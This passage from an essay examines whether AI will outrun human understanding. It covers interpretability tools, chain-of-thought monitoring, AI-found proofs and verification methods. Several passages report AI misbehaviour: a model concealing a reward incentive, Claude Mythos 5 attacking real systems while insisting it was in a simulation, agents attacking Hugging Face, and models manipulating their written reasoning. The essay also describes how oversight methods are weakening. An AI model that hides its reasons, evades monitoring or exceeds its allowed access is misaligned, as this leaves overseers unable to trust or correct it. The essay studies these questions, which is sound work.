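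The lens also doesn't show how the model connects the concepts it reads out, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misbehaving model, since well-practised bad behaviour might run outside it, as grammar does. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

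### Turning activity into text

A second method produces whole paragraphs, which can give more detail than a word list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and must reproduce the activations. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries of the text that the activations came from. They then rewarded it for descriptions from which the second network could rebuild the activations accurately.

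They scored the result as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activations).

The networks scored 0.3 to 0.4 after imitating the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, on a scale where guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

A score of 0.7 probably overstates how much of the activity the description puts into words, because the second network started as a copy of the model and already contains a lot of information about how the model behaves. Given a description of the text as an encyclopaedia entry on Korean history that breaks off after a comma, the second network can fill in much of the grammatical activity that such a text would produce, even though the description doesn't mention it. This may partly explain why a paragraph can recover more than half of the variance when the J-space accounts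 for less than a tenth.

The missing 20 to 40 per cent is just as hard to interpret, because it could be noise, detail too tedious to include in a paragraph, or something nobody could put into words.

The two networks might develop a private code, since nothing in the score rewards plain English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the second network seems to rely on the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording. But the writing got steadily worse during training.

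The method has explained some baffling behaviour in ordinary terms. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in English. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English and left the answers in the original language, and they later found data like that.

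In a second case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a line of code saying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no instruction about which number to choose, so it seems to have changed something closer to the model's reason for choosing than to the choice itself.

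The method's weakness is that its descriptions include made-up claims. When the text was about a Korean dynasty, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentioned. Descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. But false claims remained common, and training did not reduce them. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is computing, so those could be wrong more often without anyone noticing.

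If some activations represented a distinction that no human language can express, the first network would still write a paragraph in English, because that is all it can produce. The reader would see what looked like an ordinary description, perhaps a slightly muddled one.

### Distinctions with no human concept

Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may use distinctions that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. They write M for the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the set that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the distinctions that are in M but not in H xeno-representations.

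One hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person would say that each overturns an expectation. The model might be tracking something more exact, for which "overturned expectation" is only the nearest human phrase.

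They support the possibility with a counting argument. Any description that people can write down is a finite string of symbols. All such strings can go in one list, ordered by length and then alphabetically, so they are countable. A property of a network's internal state is the set of states that have it. If the network has infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that its properties can't all go in a list.

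Suppose someone claims to have a list of every property. If we number some of the network's states 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can build a new set that includes state 1 exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, state 2 exactly when the second leaves it out, and so on. This set differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no description.

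Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A network with N states has 2ᴺ properties, one for each set of states. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number more than 300 digits long. In principle, a person could describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, but most have no description much shorter than that list. The limit on describing a real network's properties is therefore a practical one.

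Pierucci and colleagues say that almost all of these properties are arbitrary divisions of the possible states, and that the network makes no use of them. The argument has the same gap as Yampolskiy's count of incompressible strings. It also applies to a mercury thermometer, which people understand perfectly well. If we treat the height of the column as a continuous quantity, there are more sets of heights than there are descriptions. The argument shows that properties with no description exist, but whether trained models use any is an empirical question, and the examples that Pierucci and colleagues give are all invented.

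Much also depends on what "adequately" means. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has only "blue". An English speaker can quickly learn the difference. If people can learn a model's distinction with a new word and some practice, the distinction only lacks a name. It would support the dog comparison only if people could not learn it however much they practised. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to know of any such distinction, and they hope that researchers will eventually be able to interpret at least some of what they find.

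### Finding a thing without knowing what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* usefully separates finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers would start with a pattern that recurs across many contexts, without first deciding what it means. They would strengthen or suppress it and check that the output changes in a specific, repeatable way. To rule out general disruption, they would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, and they would run the final test on data they hadn't used to find the pattern. After these tests, they would try to say what the pattern represents. If independent attempts to label it keep producing different answers while the pattern and its effects stay the same, it's a candidate for a xeno-representation.

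Geneticists have often been in this position, able to map a gene to a stretch of chromosome and see what happened to mice without it long before they knew what the gene did. That kind of knowledge gives people some control. If a pattern inside an AI system reliably preceded harmful actions, engineers could watch for it or suppress it without knowing what it meant. But they would have trouble predicting its effects in situations they hadn't tested, which is where knowing its meaning would help most.

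Nearly everything researchers have identified inside language models so far looks familiar, such as refusal, truth, sentiment, weekdays and spiders. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen any aliens, and suggest that researchers mostly find human concepts because they mostly search for them. That seems right, and it also applies to the two methods from Anthropic, whose output is always in words. These results are therefore weak evidence that models contain only human concepts. They aren't evidence that models contain anything else, and we should expect a large overlap with human concepts anyway because language models learn from human writing.

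The image features in the 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues may be the closest thing to a real example of something in an AI system that can't be put into human terms. Image-recognition programs used these features consistently, but people couldn't see them. That shows a limit of human eyesight, and it's much less clear that it shows one of human thought.

### Whether separate networks agree

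If networks that different teams trained on different data learned the same concepts, those concepts would probably reflect the world more than the accidents of training. This would be mildly encouraging, because people live in the same world and might be able to understand those concepts.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they move towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić later found the evidence to be weaker than it had looked. After correcting the usual measures of similarity between networks for model size, they found much less similarity in overall structure, but the networks still represented the same items as close neighbours. They called this more modest claim the Aristotelian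 Representation Hypothesis.

Two hand-drawn maps of a country can illustrate the difference. Both put the same villages next to each other, but one stretches the north and bends the coast. A traveller could use either to find the next village, but neither would be much good for working out the distance across the country.

Two machines could agree completely on a concept that people don't have. Two electronic noses, for example, might sort gases into exactly the same groups, while people had no word for any of the groups and couldn't smell the difference. We also can't tell from the machines' agreement whether people could learn the concept if somebody explained it.

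However, humans can make distinctions that they have no names for, and smell provides an example. Pierucci and colleagues describe a learned map of odours whose layout predicts smell receptor responses, nerve cell responses and behaviour in distantly related animal species. Much of that map would be hard to put into ordinary speech, because many human languages have few words for smells, yet it seems to match something that noses and brains already do.

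### The working that a model writes down

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. People who want to know a model's reasons often read this text instead of examining its activations.

A model's written reasoning is readable because models learn to write from human text, and it is informative because writing things down helps them with hard problems. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that writing helps. When they suppressed the J-space, a model got much worse at school maths problems if it had to answer straight away, but its performance fell far less if it could write out the steps. They think writing out the steps partly made up for the loss of the J-space. If so, at least some of the reasoning passes through the text.

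OpenAI has relied on reading the chain of thought more heavily than on any other method of monitoring its models, according to its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. Its policy is to train models on the results of their reasoning without grading the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in its chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect it from pressure to make it presentable, and that OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

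Nothing in this policy keeps the text readable. Training rewards whatever wording leads to good results, even if people can't follow it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which AI agents started out communicating in human language and were then rewarded only for success at a task. Their language drifted away from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints. The descriptions in the autoencoder experiment also became worse written, apparently for the same reason. Neither of these is a chain of thought, but there is no obvious reason why a chain of thought would be exempt. A company could fix the problem by grading for clear prose, but then it would be grading the working, which would reward the model for writing what graders like to see.

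By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing", though it remained critical for studying models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. He gives three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the reasoning it leaves ungraded is less clearly separate from what it supervises. Second, the models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning.

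Pachocki gives no figures, so his essay doesn't show how large the decline is. But it is fairly strong evidence of a decline, because he calls this kind of monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" and has little to gain from saying that it is going badly.

The third cause seems the most important in the long run, because it would apply even if every chain of thought stayed in perfect English. A model that can get from 21 to 42 to 49 without writing anything doesn't need to show those steps. As silent reasoning improves, the written part will cover less of the reasoning that matters. Tools like the J-lens might recover some of the rest, and Pachocki wants to combine such tools with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors with direct access to activations.

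### Clear sentences and unclear reasons

A chain of thought can be readable and still not give the reason for the model's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues recount an investigation that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were working in simulated networks with no internet access, but mistakes in the setup let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet.

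A mistaken belief that the environment was not real does not seem to fully explain the model's attacks, because they did not reliably stop when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. Anthropic revised its earlier account and warned against inferring what Claude believed only from what it wrote. When Anthropic examined the model's internals, it found weak evidence that, in some cases, the written statements were more confident than the internal state or inconsistent with it.

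Pierucci and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. Every sentence was easy to understand. The model's reasons were opaque because nobody could tell whether those sentences had much to do with what it did. The problem isn't unique to machines, since some split-brain patients invent clearly worded reasons for their actions, but a company can release a model to millions of customers.

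The volume of material is a simpler obstacle. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. Many transcripts were extremely long, and the amount of material made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. The billion-line proof poses the same problem on a larger scale. Investigators can have other AIs read the material if they trust the summaries.

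### What Pachocki means by alien

Most of Pachocki's essay concerns something less exotic than the incomprehensible mind its title suggests. He calls AI alien because it comes from a process quite unlike the one that produced human minds, and because its mix of abilities differs from ours. He argues that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, and that its capability becomes harder to judge as it overtakes them at more things. He compares studying such systems to neuroscience. Researchers can explain small mechanisms, but the overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand".

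He is describing opacity of internals, with some opacity of reasons. He doesn't say people will be unable to understand what AI produces, and he hopes it will develop therapies and advance science. His main worry is that the values a model learns in training may not carry over to new situations. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when they will, so developers have to watch how models behave, and their best way of doing that is getting worse. He concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

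People understand what a bank clerk does when he transfers money to his own account, but the bank couldn't tell beforehand that he would. Similarly, an AI could do something terrible that nobody had foreseen, even if its every action made sense afterwards. This worry doesn't require anything like the gap between a dog and a physicist, so Pachocki's essay supports a good part of step 3 of the argument, the loss of oversight, but gives little support to step 2 in its full form.

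Pierucci and colleagues distinguish his use of "alien" from several others. An AI might have alien goals, as in the view that a strange agent lies behind a chatbot's friendly persona, but people might still be able to say what those goals are. It might use alien concepts, which is their own proposal. Or it might have alien ideas, a sense they take from Artiles and colleagues, who look for scientifically coherent research directions that existing research communities would be unlikely to come up with. Once somebody writes down an idea of this last kind, it is no longer alien, and scientists can test it and argue about it like any other.

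## What people learn from machines that outplay and outprove them

A written idea can still be too hard for anyone to follow. Board games and mathematics are the best places to look for such ideas, because machines now produce moves and proofs that the best human players and mathematicians could not, and anyone can examine them. If people still couldn't understand a move or a proof after studying it for years, that would be evidence for opacity of results, which is the kind of opacity the dog comparison depends on.

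### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Experts at first took move 37 of the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, for a mistake. Go teachers had long warned that a stone there gives the opponent too much territory along the side. The move surprised Lee as much as the commentators, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that players still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. But they can discuss it in ordinary Go terms, as giving up territory at the side for influence in the centre.

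Professionals soon had similar programs at home. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

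Some of this could be copying. A professional can memorise an opening from a program without knowing why it works, and a move that appears in no earlier recorded human game may have come from a program. But a memorised opening is little use once the opponent departs from it, so the players probably understood at least part of what they adopted.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested chess players more directly. They studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess on its own, without any human games. If a program like this wins only because it calculates more, people can learn little from it. But it may also use ideas about chess that people lack, or combine familiar ideas in ways that people don't. Schut and colleagues wanted to extract those ideas and teach them to people.

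AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network, which judges positions, and a search, which tries out continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as it often does in language models. To find the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, they compared the line of play it preferred in a position with a weaker line from the same search. They looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, that gave the positions in the preferred line a higher score. Many lists would do that, so they chose the one with the smallest value of

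‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|.

Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the list leaves out most of what was irrelevant to the choice.

Next they filtered the candidates for novelty. They compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on human games, and kept only concepts containing information specific to AlphaZero's games. The human games had more varied board positions, so AlphaZero's concepts didn't look new merely because its games covered more positions.

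They also taught each concept to another AI that didn't have it, and kept only the concepts that helped that AI choose moves.

Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. In one position, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples, and their comments suggested they understood the plans.

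Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people have but is "not beyond human grasp". Their study is good evidence that some superhuman knowledge can be taught, but it included only four players, and some of the players' improvement could have come from practice.

The filtering also limits what the result can show, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the second AI could learn. If AlphaZero had ideas too complicated for anyone to pick up, the procedure would have discarded them. The grandmasters could still have failed, though, since a network might learn something that a person can't.

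The players were also among the people in the world best able to learn from the puzzles. A club player might study the same ones for a month and learn nothing. If most superhuman ideas are this hard to learn, a few hundred specialists will understand them and everyone else will have to trust the specialists, roughly as they already do with quantum mechanics.

*The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on AI in science, points out that chess grandmasters are stronger than ever because they study with chess programs, called engines, but that engines still make many moves no human fully understands. This gap in understanding has lasted for almost thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An engine may prefer a quiet pawn move because it wins in most of several million continuations, and there may be no reason shorter than the list of continuations. A grandmaster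 could check any one of them, so the move would be beyond human understanding only in practice, because there are too many to check.

People have also stopped being useful partners to chess machines. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. According to the essay, a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Players kept learning from the machines, but the machines improved faster.

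### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no names for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

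They tried the idea on a language model by adding made-up words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. Putting one of the new words in a request let them control the length of the answer, and another made the answers more varied.

These experiments taught a machine words for concepts people already have, though, such as length and variety. The dog comparison is about people learning a machine's concepts, and a new word may not be enough for that. Physicists have had the word "entropy" since 1865, and students still need weeks of exercises to learn what it means.

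### A fast translation and a slow one

Mathematicians got their first major test of this kind in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. The model built arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes.

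The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. Park (2026) stresses in *Automation Without Understanding* that these experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the model's argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. The connection to number theory surprised people, but they could follow it once someone wrote it up well.

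The next big result has been much harder to absorb. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether they can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had shown they can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper. Two weeks later, mathematicians could still learn little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Most of them believed the proof because OpenAI had also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

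Their complaints were mostly about the writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Rewriting wouldn't help if the paper depended on concepts that no human could form.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who worked through all 166 pages of the paper might have been studying an argument that no software had checked.

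### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of math results from an unreleased AI model, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published summaries of how it approached ten of them.

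Mathematicians post thousands of papers in an ordinary month, so 722 is not an impossible number. But a specialist has to work out what is new in each of these papers, and she can't email the author. Outsiders couldn't ask the model to explain a step either, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that claims that a single agent had solved these problems in one go should be treated as unverified until people could replicate them.

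OpenAI revealed even less about a result it announced on 26 October. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. It then kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Because outsiders aren't allowed to read the proof, their failure to understand it isn't evidence that it is beyond human understanding.

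### A proof in seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how accurately a known formula estimates the number of prime numbers below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the error is as small as it can be, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

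Alpöge published no version of the claimed proof for people to read. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At an hour a page and 2,000 hours a year, a mathematician would need 125 years to read 250,000 pages.

This is the closest anyone has come to the imaginary proof of a billion lines, and its length may again be misleading. Alpöge has said that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for.

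Alpöge could already give a partial outline, though. His announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the proof back to an argument by the mathematician Stepanov that settles a version of the problem for function fields. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point. Mathematicians can detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but it's unclear what differentiating a whole number would mean. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would take a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

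An outsider won't learn much from this outline, but a number theorist can see what problem the step solves and why its size is surprising. A physicist couldn't explain even that much of her work to a dog. However, the outline may not be reliable. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, that Claude supplied key steps, and that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". So for at least a few days, almost every expert accepted a proof that nobody fully understood.

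Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in that state. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to publish a proof the author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who had found the right book in a library of all possible books, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford said mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true.

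That work began quickly. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explaining the proof's methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. In a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Probably no one is expert in all of that, so a group may understand the proof before any one person does.

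An AI-assisted result is also easier to read when people have put more work into presenting it. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. Alpöge's proof came last. A readable but incomplete paper on Navier–Stokes by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University came second, and a readable proof that another set of fluid equations can break down came first.

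AI can help people read mathematics, as well as producing more of it than they can read. On the same day, Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

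### Discoveries that nobody can absorb

*The Legibility Problem* extends these worries to the rest of science. It deals with whether people will understand what AI systems produce, which it separates from whether people can see inside them. It predicts that AI scientists will have no reason of their own to keep to human categories and may write for other AIs. They may also form research communities whose concepts change faster than people can track. Discoveries could then be "stranded" in a mass of output that no laboratory, hospital or regulator can interpret or use.

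The essay supports the claim about concepts with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a field sometimes replaces its basic ideas with others that don't translate into the old ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, replaced solid particles with wave functions. Such changes have taken generations, but AI might compress them into years or months.

But people did learn the new concepts after those revolutions. Older physicists who never accepted quantum mechanics had students who did, and an undergraduate can now learn the basics in a year or two. People may be able to learn new concepts from scratch even if those concepts don't translate into the old ones, much as a child learns a first language without translating it. Kuhn's history therefore gives little support to the idea that people would never understand a superintelligent AI's concepts. It does suggest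 that they may need a long time to catch up, and a new framework might replace the old one before they had finished learning it.

The essay also claims that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, but its own example of metformin fits this claim badly. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some seventy years, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The essay's answer is that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments. That history helps explain why doctors trust it, but trials can show that a drug lowers blood sugar whether or not a human invented it. To use a drug, people need to understand what it is for and how to make it, but often not how it works.

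The volume of discoveries seems to be the more serious problem, since it could leave people permanently behind even if they could understand every single result. Suppose AI systems produce 100 important results a year and people manage to explain 60. After ten years, 400 results would be waiting. If people took them in order, the newest would wait nearly seven years, and after another ten years the wait would be more than thirteen. In reality people would start with the results that seemed most useful, so they might never get to some of the others. (The numbers are invented, but the backlog grows whenever production stays ahead of explanation.)

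Much therefore depends on whether people get faster at explaining. The essay proposes AI systems designed to explain results instead of discovering them, and new archives for AI findings. Companies have a reason to build such systems if customers can't use results they don't understand. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante similarly expects demand for human experts who can work out what an AI has done. He draws on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Those who had tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones trusted the news less afterwards, including that newspaper, but they visited it more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. The experiment did not test whether anyone would pay for a clear explanation of mathematics such as theta lifts.

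Park worries that the United States is losing the people who could do this work. After months of uncertainty over federal funding, Harvard cut its intake of doctoral students in mathematics by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new ones with funding. To show why such people are needed, he describes a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use with clocks. Researchers were able to work out that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle only because they already knew the relevant mathematics. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao also fears for young mathematicians, who may lose years of work when an AI solves their problem first.

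So far people have partly caught up with machines, usually late. They have taken new ideas from Go and chess programs, and they understood the Erdős result almost at once. The hardest proofs are only weeks or months old, so it is too early to tell whether people will come to understand them. The Riemann proof should be a good test, because many talented people badly want to know why it works and will have AI to help them. If they still don't understand it in thirty years, even with cleaned-up code and good teaching, the dog comparison will look much stronger.

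Delay in understanding a proof does little harm in pure mathematics, since the mathematical facts don't change while people read it. Delay matters much more when people have to decide quickly whether to let an AI go ahead with a plan, unless they have some way to judge the plan without understanding it.

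## Checking results that nobody understands

People can judge many results they don't understand, because checking a result can be far easier than finding it. With pencil and paper, it takes a while to find two primes that multiply to 1,022,117, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 1,009 and 1,013 do. This weakens the inference from step 2 of the argument to step 3, the loss of oversight, which assumes that people can't judge what they don't understand. Whether people could oversee a superintelligence depends partly on how many of the things it does are much easier to check than to do.

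### A billion multiplications and three million

A matrix is a table of numbers. If two matrices A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product has a million entries, and the schoolbook method needs 1,000 multiplications per entry, or a billion in all. If an AI claims that a matrix C equals AB, people can test the claim without multiplying A by B, using a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

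The tester picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3 million multiplications, because the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times and each time takes a million. The two results always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

To see why, suppose C is wrong in row i and column j. The two results match at position i only if a certain sum is zero, and one term in that sum is r_j times the error. Whatever the other 999 numbers in the list are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, and passes twenty with a probability of at most

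(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million. Twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, or 6 per cent of the original work.

The tester doesn't need to know how the AI found C, or what the numbers are about. But the AI must not know the random lists in advance, since it is easy to make a wrong matrix that passes for one particular list. Less mathematical tests can also fail when they are predictable, as when a restaurant that knows the health inspector is coming cleans its kitchen that morning.

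### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, the language that mathematicians used to check the 2026 proofs, does something similar for logic. Its kernel, a fairly small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on what the theorem is for. People can therefore believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true without anyone reading all 17 million lines, as long as someone reads the few lines that state it and the definitions behind them.

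Those few lines can mislead. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when calculated in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because there is no natural number below zero. Suppose an AI proves that a trading plan never loses money, and the formal statement defines profit as revenue minus costs, in natural numbers. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be true of any plan, even one that bankrupted the company, because every loss would count as a profit of zero.

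Park describes two attempts to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. In one, an automated system needed number theory missing from Lean's libraries and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the translation by assuming the two deepest results it needed, so Lean verified only that the conjecture is false if those two results are true. Mathematicians are confident that they are, based on a century of human work rather than a check in Lean.

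Park wants AI systems to put the claims behind any important decision into a form that software can check. This would help wherever people can write down exactly what they want, as they often can in mathematics and in parts of software and chip design. It would help much less with a claim that a drug is safe for children, because nobody can define a child's body in a formal language such as Lean. People can rely on a checker without understanding the proof, but they still have to understand the statement being proved and know whether its assumptions hold in the world.

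### Questioning someone who sees more

A person can sometimes verify a claim about something he can't perceive. Suppose a man who is completely colour-blind has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them. He repeats this twenty times. If she can see a difference, she will be right every time, but if there is none, her chance of guessing right all twenty times is less than one in a million.

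He ends up almost certain that the balls differ, though he still has no idea what red looks like. People could use the same method on an AI that claimed to detect a distinction they had no concept for. They would learn that the distinction was real, but not whether it mattered.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff made this idea precise in 1985 with the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying. Adi Shamir later completed a proof that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is determining which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

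So the unstated premise of step 3, that judging always requires understanding, is false. But these theorems apply only to questions with an exact mathematical form and to a verifier who never makes a mistake.

### Two AIs and a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version for ordinary questions. Two AIs, each rewarded for winning, argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information.

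Their example with prime numbers shows how this could work. Alice claims that there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The judge can't count them, so he asks her how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half. After about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

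In symbols, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win a debate of two statements if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

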